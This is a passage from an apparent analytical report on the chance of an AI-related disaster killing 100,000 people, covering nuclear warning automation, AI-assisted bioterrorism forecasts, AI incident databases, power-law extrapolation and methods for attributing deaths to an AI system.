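Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a strike within minutes, so nobody can say how close the world came to war. But tension was high, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

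*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that automation could make such errors more or less likely. Automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. In a warning centre, it could process data faster, giving leaders more time to decide, and transmit their orders more reliably. But officers may trust a system they do not understand, and software that follows fixed rules often fails in situations its designers did not foresee, such as an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. An enemy can also fool newer systems that learn from data by feeding them doctored input.

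A simple calculation shows how a better warning system could still increase the risk:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that a false alarm leads to a launch

Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years, with a 1% chance that it leads to a launch. The risk of a launch is then 0.1% a year. Now suppose new software halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust it so much that the chance of each one leading to a launch rises to 3%. The risk is now 0.15% a year. If officers instead use the time the software saves to check each alarm, and that chance falls to 0.5%, the risk drops to 0.025% a year. These numbers are all guesses. The chance that a false alarm leads to a launch is especially hard to estimate, because no false alarm ever has.

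Horowitz and colleagues expect the most dangerous uses of automation in countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate. A government that expects an enemy to destroy its missiles or kill its leaders in the first few minutes of an attack has a reason to remove steps that wait for a human decision. AI in conventional weapons could increase that fear. If it helped one country find another's missile launchers or submarines, the second country might give its officers less time to question an alarm.

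Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar statements that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equivalent public pledge.

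These promises address the danger of a machine launching missiles by itself. They do less to prevent a launch based on a false alarm, because a president who acts on a mistaken warning is still a human making the decision. The Soviet Union would have met the same standard if Petrov had believed the warning on his screen and Soviet leaders had launched missiles in response.

### Epidemics

The clearest published forecasts of AI-related deaths on this scale concern epidemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* uses the same threshold of 100,000 deaths. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause such an epidemic in 2028. They then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained certain abilities or if governments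 and companies took certain precautions.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best teams of human virologists on the test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports that the researchers then gave the test to virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best teams in April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then.

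The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. The experts thought an AI able to pass the test was years away, so they may have imagined that it could also do much else. When an AI passed so early, some of them might reasonably have decided that the test was easier than they had assumed, or less relevant to a real attack. Others might have concluded that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, and raised their estimates further. The researchers would have to ask them again to learn their current estimates.

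Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately models attackers who act alone, combining historical cases with expert estimates. In its main scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85% gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far more than 100,000. Six experts and five top forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar median estimates, but their forecasts were all highly uncertain.

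The table converts these yearly risks into the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, assuming that the risk stays constant.

| Forecast | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, no conditions | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |
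| Righetti, lone attackers without the AI help | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Righetti, lone attackers with the AI help | 1.0% | 10% |

The best experimental evidence so far gives some reason to doubt the higher numbers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt the same biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

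The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A standard calculation gives a 95% range from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. That would exclude the ten-point improvement in Righetti's scenario, at least for these models, these tasks and people with this little training. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones. Its result suggests that in 2025, models that passed a written test did not give beginners much practical help, but it is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

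If an epidemic happened, investigators might never find out whether the attacker had used AI, but the forecasts suggest roughly what share of such epidemics would depend on AI. If AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, four out of five would not have happened without it. With safeguards, the risk is 0.4% and the share falls to one in four. Both estimates assume that AI causes the whole increase, which the experts' answers do not establish. The attacker would be guilty in every case.

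The safeguards behind the 0.4% estimate are measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. The experts also considered a rule that the most advanced models must remain proprietary, so that nobody can download them and remove their protections. Screening would still work against an attacker with an unrestricted model, because the attacker may still need to order genetic material.

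## How likely is an AI incident of this size?

No known AI incident has killed anywhere near 100,000 people, so nobody can calculate the chance of an incident that large from past cases. Most forecasts concern either much smaller disasters, with 50 or 100 deaths, or much larger ones that kill millions. An estimate for 100,000 deaths has to be worked out from these, and it depends heavily on how quickly the odds fall as disasters get bigger.

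### Fatal incidents so far

Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public archives for incidents in which AI killed people or nearly did, using words such as "kill" and "suicide". Two of the archives were the AI Incident Database and the OECD's automated monitor. The third also accepts incidents that involve no AI. Tuovinen sorted the results into five groups:

- robots, including vehicles and weapons, with over 50 incidents;
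- essential services, such as a gunfire detector involved in a police raid in which a teenager died;
- hazardous guidance, mainly navigation apps whose directions led people to their deaths;
- algorithmic recommendations, such as social media feeds that promoted self-harm;
- conversational agents, with two suspected suicides at the time.

Well over 30 of the robot incidents were fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles, mostly Teslas. About 15 were military, and in almost all of those a human operator decided to attack. Some of the robots had no AI; a surgeon or a drone pilot controlled them remotely.

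The archives have grown quickly since then. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1825 by November 2026. The OECD monitor's list is much longer, at about 14,652 incidents and hazards, because it collects them automatically from news articles and includes events that harmed nobody.

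Few of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern deaths. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into groups. The largest group, with 27 incidents, is scams and impersonation, and only 18 incidents involve machines or warning systems in the physical world. Atherton warns against using the group sizes to judge how often each kind of incident happens. For example, the database added many fake election videos from Kosovo because an editor went looking for them.

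A rising count of AI incidents can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that analysts should estimate use and harm separately, and should not report a trend when the data are too poor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, suggests that incidents per use are falling while the largest single losses are rising. Its public examples of rising losses, neither of which involved a death, are a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 and a 2025 lawsuit over false AI search results that cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

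### Why the death counts are wrong in both directions

Tesla's crashes show that deaths involving an automated system can be mistaken for ordinary accidents. American carmakers must report a serious crash if a driver-assistance system was on within about 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla has reported 3,763 such crashes and blacked out the description in 99.9% of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026). Electrek matched the remaining details, such as the city and the time, to local news stories, and by October 2026 it had found nine fatal crashes that police and reporters had treated as ordinary accidents (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). In Moraine, Ohio, a Tesla hit and killed a motorcyclist, and every news outlet called the car only "a sedan".

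A driving system can be on during a crash without having caused it. According to public testimony to the Oregon Legislature, 65 deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot had been reported by October 2025, and federal investigations or expert testimony had verified 54 of them. A public spreadsheet called *Tesla Deaths* had reached case 553 by then, but it includes crashes where nobody claimed that Autopilot was on, so its death toll varies widely depending on which column is used.

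None of this gives a death rate. Tesla reported 826 driver-assistance crashes in the first half of 2026, up 73% from the same months of 2025, but it does not publish mileage figures that outsiders can check, so they can't rule out that the risk per mile fell.

Deaths caused by AI are just as easy to overcount. The OECD monitor includes an entry that attributes more than 160 deaths in the Minab school strike in Iran to an AI targeting error, although investigators have not established what the software contributed. The AI Incident Database lists Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people, so a total of the deaths in every listed event would include over half of 100,000 from this entry alone. But these deaths should not be counted,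 because they would have happened without AI. A phone without the alert system would have given no warning either.

Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024, the model found two entries with one case each. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of the 2025 cases came from a few entries that described a general pattern, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

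The databases also mix accidents with crimes. MIT researchers use a language model to classify the incidents, and about half are labeled intentional, a share that rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Most of the growth is probably fraud and fake images, which are weak evidence about the risk of a mass accident.

### Older disasters of this size

A single engineering accident has very rarely killed 100,000 people. The clearest candidate is from August 1975, when the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in the Chinese province of Henan failed after a typhoon. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to about 240,000. The low figure includes only drownings, and the higher ones add later deaths from hunger and disease.

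Two other disasters probably killed fewer than 100,000 people. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed 3,787 people according to the state government, and other estimates reach about 25,000. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 killed about 30 people within months. United Nations agencies estimated that cancer would eventually kill 4,000 of the most exposed people, while Greenpeace estimated 93,000 eventual cancer deaths.

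One disaster of this size in roughly a century would suggest a 21% chance that some technology will cause another by 2050. If AI accounted for a tenth of that risk, the chance of an AI-caused disaster would be about 2%. But a single case is consistent with anything from one such disaster every 18 years to one every 4,000 years, so this estimate is little better than a guess.

Engineers can also calculate a system's risk from its design. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that safety studies of nuclear plants put the worst accident at about 100,000 later deaths, with a chance of one in 100 million or less per reactor per year. With 400 reactors, that is at most once in 250,000 years. The paper's comparison with real accidents gives reason to distrust such figures. At the most pessimistic rate in the studies,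 about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity should have occurred worldwide by 2012, but there had been two to four.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance it would come by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, this gives a chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

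Forecasting Research Institute participants most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The Minab strike killed about three times the threshold number of people. A 62% forecast therefore makes sense only if most participants did not consider that strike AI-driven, or were thinking only of later events.

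*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a second large survey, used a much higher threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and could change their ratings after reading each other's reasons. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level if governments and companies did nothing new. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% with practical precautions.

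The top level starts at more than one million deaths, but an expert could also reach it with $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy, because MIT FutureTech told participants to use whichever kind of harm scored highest. A toll of 100,000 falls one level down, in a group that runs from about 100 deaths to a million, so the survey has no figure for it. Adding up the 24 percentages would also be a mistake. The risks overlap, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that the answers express beliefs and that the survey did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

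Forecasting websites provide several more numbers, though all of those in the table date from early 2025 and may have changed a lot since.

| Forecast | Threshold | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% |
| MIT survey, late 2025, highest single risk | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
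| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | 25% |
| Manifold | 1,000 deaths | Before 2029 | 55% |
| Manifold | 10,000 deaths | Before 2029 | 56% |
| Manifold | 1 million deaths or $100 billion, misuse included | Before 2030 | 32% |

Manifold's price for 10,000 deaths is one point higher than its price for 1,000. They can't both be right, because every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A one-point gap is trivial, but prices this close imply that nearly every disaster that kills 1,000 people would kill 10,000. Each of these markets had fewer than 15 traders. The matching market for 100,000 deaths had 28, which is still too few to take its price seriously. The Metaculus forecast of 80% came from 136 forecasters.

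The expert panel's answers imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, while Metaculus users gave 80% before 2032. Different financial thresholds probably explain much of this gap. The Metaculus question requires twice as many deaths, but its alternative threshold for financial damage is a hundred times lower. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, so a similar outage caused by an AI malfunction would meet that threshold even if nobody died.

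The thresholds also differ widely in how much money they equate with one death. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives $2 billion per death for the expert panel, $10 million for the lower Metaculus question and $100,000 for the MIT survey. Job losses alone could reach the MIT survey's top level. One participant, quoted by PPC Land, objected that 200 graphic designers out of work for a year would lose more than $1 million. At the $50,000 salary in that example, two million unemployed workers would lose $100 billion in a year.

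There is also little evidence that people forecast AI well. When Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, many gave ranges for an AI's rank in a programming contest that were so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever the result. The biosecurity experts underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists.

### Is a first disaster overdue?

Goedecke's *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* compares language models with railways and aircraft. The first public passenger locomotive began service in 1825, and the first mass-casualty railway accident came 17 years later, when at least 50 people died near Paris. The first passenger flight was in 1908, and 11 years later an airliner crash killed 12 people. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Goedecke expects the first big AI disaster to involve an AI agent that a government or company connects to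 something like debt collection, health insurance or evictions.

By this comparison, a disaster is not yet overdue, because the same intervals after ChatGPT's release would end in 2033 and 2039. The result depends heavily on the choice of invention, since starting with Tesla's Autopilot in 2015 moves the earlier date to 2026. The analogy also suggests that the first disaster will be small. No accident has come close to 100,000 deaths in two centuries of railways and more than a century of passenger flight. The worst in aviation, a collision of two airliners in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. But one fault in shared software could affect millions of users at once, while a train or an aircraft can kill only the people on board and those nearby.

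Some of Carlini's readers expected few deaths because they thought nobody would connect AI directly to large critical infrastructure within six years. That fits today's power grids, but operators want AI to do more, so the argument is weaker for 2050. It also doesn't cover AI that already steers cars or proposes targets for military strikes.

### From 50 deaths to 100,000

For many kinds of disaster, the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly as a power of that size. Statisticians call this a power law. Applied to the expert panel's forecast, it gives:

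chance of at least 100,000 deaths = 62% × (50 / 100,000)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely if α = 1, but about a third as likely if α = 0.5. Since 100,000 is 2,000 times 50, small differences in α greatly change the estimated likelihood.

Wars have low exponents. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) gives values between 0.54 and 0.64 for three databases of conflicts, after conversion to the form used here. (The paper reports the exponent for the chance of an exact size, which is larger by one.) *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives 0.4 to 0.7 for wars. Single attacks within a war are much less likely to be huge, with an exponent of about 1.5 in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*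 (2019) after the same conversion.

| α | Where researchers found a similar value | Chance of 100,000 deaths by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Wars, lowest estimates | 3% |
| 0.5 | All recorded disasters from 1900 to 2013 | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | Nuclear accidents, measured in dollars | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | Miscellaneous accidents | 0.14% |
| 1 | Slightly above the range for miscellaneous accidents | 0.03% |
| 1.5 | Single attacks within wars | 0.0007% |

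The row for miscellaneous accidents, which excludes industrial and transport accidents, is probably the best match for a malfunction, but it is based on little data. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti had data on 1,062 of these accidents, which killed 62,822 people in total. Applying their exponent to an accident with 100,000 deaths means extrapolating far beyond any accident in the data.

The starting figure of 62% also needs adjusting, because it includes disasters that cost $100 billion and kill nobody. If these made up a third of the total, the 1.4% would fall to 0.9%. But the formula allows for only one event, when several could happen. A 62% chance of at least one event implies about one on average, and accounting for this raises each result by about half.

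The two Metaculus forecasts imply an exponent of 0.5, because the chance falls from 80% to 25% when the number of deaths rises tenfold. If the chance keeps falling at that rate, it is about 2.5% for 100,000 deaths before 2032. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the financial threshold also rises 200-fold between the two questions.

### Why the power law may not hold

Sornette and colleagues explain the pattern in nuclear accidents with a model of cascades, in which a failure breaks through one safety barrier after another and does more damage each time. Suppose each barrier stops half the failures that reach it, and the rest do four times as much damage. The exponent is then 0.5, and about one in 45 failures that kill 50 people goes on to kill 100,000. If better barriers let only a quarter through, the exponent rises to 1 and the share falls to one in 2,000.

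Nuclear operators seem to have been better at preventing accidents than at containing them. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the share that became very costly. If the same is true of AI developers, a fall in the number of incidents will not show that an incident has become less likely to turn into a disaster.

Every power law must also stop holding above some size. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) points out that an exponent as low as the one for wars implies an infinite average death toll, although no war can kill more people than exist. The paper instead fits a curve that bends down as it approaches the world's population. Many AI systems have a far lower limit. Waymo's fleet, for example, is too small to kill 100,000 people in one failure, whatever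 the exponent.

Common-cause failures could make outcomes depart from the law in the other direction. If 100 million cars ran the same software, a fault might kill a handful of people or tens of thousands, but rarely a number in between. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how a small random change near a critical threshold can push an AI system into sudden, very large failure. The paper does not estimate how close any real system is to such a threshold.

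The expert panel's own answers also conflict with the lower rows of the table. The panel put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. That would be far more than 100,000 deaths, so the panel must think that a toll of at least 100,000 is at least as likely. For slow progress, a power law through both of the panel's forecasts has an exponent of only 0.25 and gives about a 9% chance of 100,000 deaths by 2050. For rapid progress, the exponent is only 0.15 and the chance is about 20%.

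Much of that higher figure probably comes from risks other than narrow systems, because the panel's catastrophe could include AI that acts against human wishes. Some of it comes from deliberate killing. The biosecurity experts' estimate of 0.3% a year for human-caused epidemics adds up to about 7% by 2050, with or without AI. For a sudden accident with a narrow system, a chance below 1% by 2050 seems more reasonable, although the evidence could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

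The likely causes also change with the size of the disaster. A one-day blackout can kill 50 people, but killing 100,000 would probably take a long national blackout. The causes the panel ranked first for a small disaster are therefore unlikely causes of a large one, and war and disease are more likely.

These forecasts are about recognisable events, so they barely cover slow harm. But the history of approved products, particularly the heart drugs of the 1980s, gives more reason to expect a death toll of this size than the history of explosions and crashes does.

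## How can a death be traced to an AI system rather than to a person?

Investigators can often show that a death would not have happened without an AI system. Showing that the system, and not a person, is responsible is much harder, because the death usually also depended on something a person did. When the harm is slow, investigators can use statistics to establish that a system killed 100,000 people and still be unable to identify any of them.

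### The but-for test

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The invented dosing tool proposes too much of a heart drug for people with weak kidneys. In one case, it proposes a fatal dose, a doctor approves it, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if the tool had proposed a safe dose, if the doctor had refused the fatal one, or if the developer had delayed the release until it had tested the tool on kidney patients. The tool's proposal, the doctor's approval and the developer's early release are all but-for causes, so the but-for test is no basis for picking one over the others.

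In other cases the test finds no cause. Suppose a nurse, by a separate mistake, gives the same patient a fatal dose of a sedative at the same moment. The sedative would have killed the patient without the tool's error, and the heart drug would have done so without the nurse's, so neither error is a but-for cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes the same problem in an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single vote changed the result, so by this test none of them caused the victory.

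Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, had already proposed a definition of an "actual cause" that handles such cases. A factor is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it after some hypothetical change to the other facts. If the nurse had not made a mistake, the patient's survival would have depended on the tool's dose, so the tool's error is an actual cause. The nurse's mistake is also an actual cause by the same reasoning.

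The hypothetical changes need a limit, or too many things would count as causes. Suppose the sedative kills the patient before the heart drug takes effect. If investigators hypothetically removed the sedative, the heart drug would still look decisive. The definition therefore also requires that the factor still produce the outcome when investigators hold the steps in between as they really were. The heart drug never actually took effect, so if investigators keep that fact fixed and remove the sedative, the patient survives. The tool's error is then not a cause of the death, although the tool is just as faulty as before.

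### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern extend this definition into a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before this factor made the difference. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

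For the overdose that a proper check would have caught, k is 0, because correcting the tool's error, the doctor's approval or the developer's release would have saved the patient on its own. Each therefore scores 1. For the two separate fatal errors, k is 1, because one error has to be removed before the other determines whether the patient dies, so the tool and the nurse each score 1/2.

These scores add up to 3 in the first case, so they are not shares of guilt. A score of 1 means that changing that factor alone would have prevented the death, which helps with prevention but again does not distinguish the tool from the doctor. The tool's score also halves if a nurse makes a second fatal mistake, but that would be a poor reason to hold the developer less responsible.

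*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the score for using only the smallest set of changes and ignoring how many such sets a factor belongs to. It proposes the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the parties that produced it. If the errors are corrected one at a time, a factor's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its correction is the one that saves the patient.

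| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool proposes an overdose, the doctor approves it, and the developer released the tool untested | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| The tool and the nurse each make a fatal error | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The tool's overdose is fatal by itself; the doctor also prescribes a fatal drug combination and the pharmacist misses it | 1/2 each | Tool 2/3, doctor 1/6, pharmacist 1/6 |

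The Shapley shares add up to 1 and seem fairer in the last row, where every way to save the patient includes correcting the tool. But they depend on how many links an investigator divides the chain into. If a regulator also approved the tool in the first case, each share drops to a quarter, so a developer could shrink its own share by adding sign-offs.

No mathematical result settles which method is right. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) acknowledges that none settles even the definition of a cause. Under the definition it proposes, the tool's error and the nurse's error are together the cause, and each alone is only part of it.

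### Duty and foresight

A visitor who could have unplugged the drug pump, but did not know anything was wrong, also scores 1. The score does not reflect whose job it was to act. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that a definition of cause also needs information about what normally happens. Visitors normally leave pumps alone, so the visitor's inaction does not stand out as a cause, while a doctor's skipped check does. This works less well in a hospital where doctors have skipped the check for years. Skipping it there is usual but not proper, so an investigator has to choose which of these "normal" means.

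Chockler and Halpern account for foresight with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. Only that marksman causes the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

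Suppose the doctor had good reason to think that one proposed dose in 1,000 was fatal. The doctor's responsibility for the death is still 1, but the degree of blame is 0.001. If the hospital had sent a warning that the tool gives one kidney patient in 20 a fatal dose, and the doctor should have read it, the degree of blame rises to 0.05. A developer that never tests its tool on kidney patients can truthfully say it knew of no danger. Judging it by what it actually knew would reward ignorance, so what it should have known matters more.

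Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that neither measure accounts for intentions or for what else a person could have done. By their definition, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but judging his decision also requires comparing it with the alternatives.

People's judgements roughly follow the degree of responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), but other factors also affect them. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding the developer to a story appeared to make participants see the AI as less in control of its behaviour, although the AI behaved the same way. A jury's view of an AI system may therefore depend on which companies are also in court.

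### A proven toll without a provable victim

Now suppose that past rates predict 500,000 deaths among the dosing tool's patients over five years, but 600,000 die. The excess of 100,000 is far too large to be chance. The relative risk, which is the death rate with the tool divided by the rate without it, is 1.2. The usual formula for the chance that the tool caused a particular death is:

probability of causation = 1 − 1 / relative risk

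At a relative risk of 1.2, the probability that the tool caused any given death is one in six. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more than 50% likely to be true. If all 600,000 families sued with only this evidence, every claim would fail, even though the tool had caused 100,000 of the deaths.

A family can show a greater than 50% chance that an exposure caused a death when the relative risk is above 2. Some American courts have adopted this as a rule, including in 1982 cases about a swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder, quoted in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. Others treat a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among several, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for American judges. Britain's Supreme Court discussed the rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* without settling it, according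 to Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021). In Merck's trials, high-dose Vioxx users had about five times the normal risk of a heart attack, which gives a probability of 80%, well above the threshold.

More detailed data can change the result. Suppose all the excess deaths were among patients with weak kidneys, of whom 180,000 died, compared with the 80,000 expected from the past rate. The relative risk in this group would be 2.25 and the probability of causation would be 56%. All 180,000 families could then show that the tool probably killed their relative, although 80,000 of them would be wrong. The other 420,000 families would have no case.

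Ruling out other causes also lowers the relative risk needed to attribute a case to an exposure. The National Academies give the example of a disease in which genes account for half of the ordinary cases. For a patient without those genes, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough. At a relative risk of 1.2, a family would have to rule out more than four-fifths of the ordinary causes of death, which is seldom possible for an elderly heart patient.

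The one-in-six figure depends on several assumptions, which the National Academies set out for harmful substances. Applied to the dosing tool, they are:

- the tool really caused the excess, and the hospitals that bought it did not simply have sicker patients;
- the patient in question was typical of the group;
- the tool caused deaths that would not otherwise have happened, instead of bringing them forward;
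- the tool's effect adds to that of other causes and does not multiply it;
- the tool did not also save some of its patients.

The assumption about timing is never strictly true of deaths, because every patient dies eventually. Suppose the patients would have died at a steady rate of 100,000 a year without the tool, and the tool brought each death forward by up to a year. Over five years, 600,000 would die instead of 500,000, and the formula would still give one in six, although the tool had shortened all 600,000 lives. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005), courts count something as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, so the true probability here would be 100%. Working out how many deaths came early requires a biological model of the disease, which researchers rarely have.

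The other assumptions can fail just as badly. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but together they raise it 50- to 60-fold, so neither number gives the right probability of causation for a smoker who worked with asbestos. If the dosing tool had killed 150,000 people and saved 50,000, the excess would still be 100,000, but the tool would have caused one death in four.

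For this reason, Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, treats the formula as a minimum. If the study is sound and the patient typical, a relative risk of 20 means the chance of causation is at least 95%, but a relative risk below 2 does not mean it is under 50%. Broadbent was criticising South Korea's Supreme Court, which had held that a statistical link does not necessarily show that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. The argument is correct, but it helps the families in the example only if they have further evidence about the individual patient.

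### Logs and replays

The evidence linking a death to an AI system may be a log. A useful log records the data the system received, the exact software version and settings, the output, what the doctor saw on the screen, and what the doctor did next and how quickly. With such records, an investigator could identify the patients who received too high a dose for their kidneys instead of relying on averages.

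A log can mislead if it covers too short a time. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes federal findings that in many crashes of cars with driver assistance, the system had passed control to the driver less than one second before impact. A log of only the moment of impact would show the driver in control. It would have to include the preceding seconds to show that the driver had no time to act.

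Investigators can also replay the event by giving the same version of the software the same input. If it proposes the fatal dose every time, the cause was not a passing fault such as a lost connection. Investigators can then change one input at a time. If the hospital's records system failed to pass on the patient's kidney results, and the tool proposes a safe dose once it has them, much of the fault lies with the records system, although a well-designed tool would not have proposed a dose without the results.

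Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single replay is weak evidence. If the fatal dose appears in 30 of 1,000 replays, the model makes this error about 3% of the time for this patient. That rate can support a log that shows the error, but it can't replace the log. It also helps show whether the developer could have foreseen the error, since 200 tests on similar patients would have had a 99.8% chance of producing it at least once.

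Investigators can replay an incident only if someone has kept the version of the software that was running at the time, along with the maps, reference data and settings it used. The developer may rightly repair the fault the next day, and the current software will then give the correct answer. A hospital that uses the model over the internet usually has no copy of the old version, so only the developer can preserve one, and the developer may have the most to lose if it is examined.

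The people harmed have even less access to the evidence. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite constant complaints, neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

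### What a competent person would have done

Claiming that a system caused a death means comparing what happened with some alternative, and Höfler notes that choosing the alternative is the first difficulty. Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey caused no deaths compared with having no alerts, but many people may have died who would have lived if the alerts had worked as designed. An investigator therefore has to say which alternative they used.

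When an AI system does work that people used to do, the natural comparison is often a competent person. If a patient dies from a dose that an AI tool proposed, an investigator could give 20 doctors the patient's file without the proposal and ask each for a dose. The doctors should not know that the patient died, because errors look more obvious in hindsight. If 18 choose a safe dose, the patient would probably have survived if a doctor had chosen the dose. If 15 choose the same fatal dose, a doctor would probably have killed the patient too, and the error may lie in a medical guideline that the doctors and the tool both followed.

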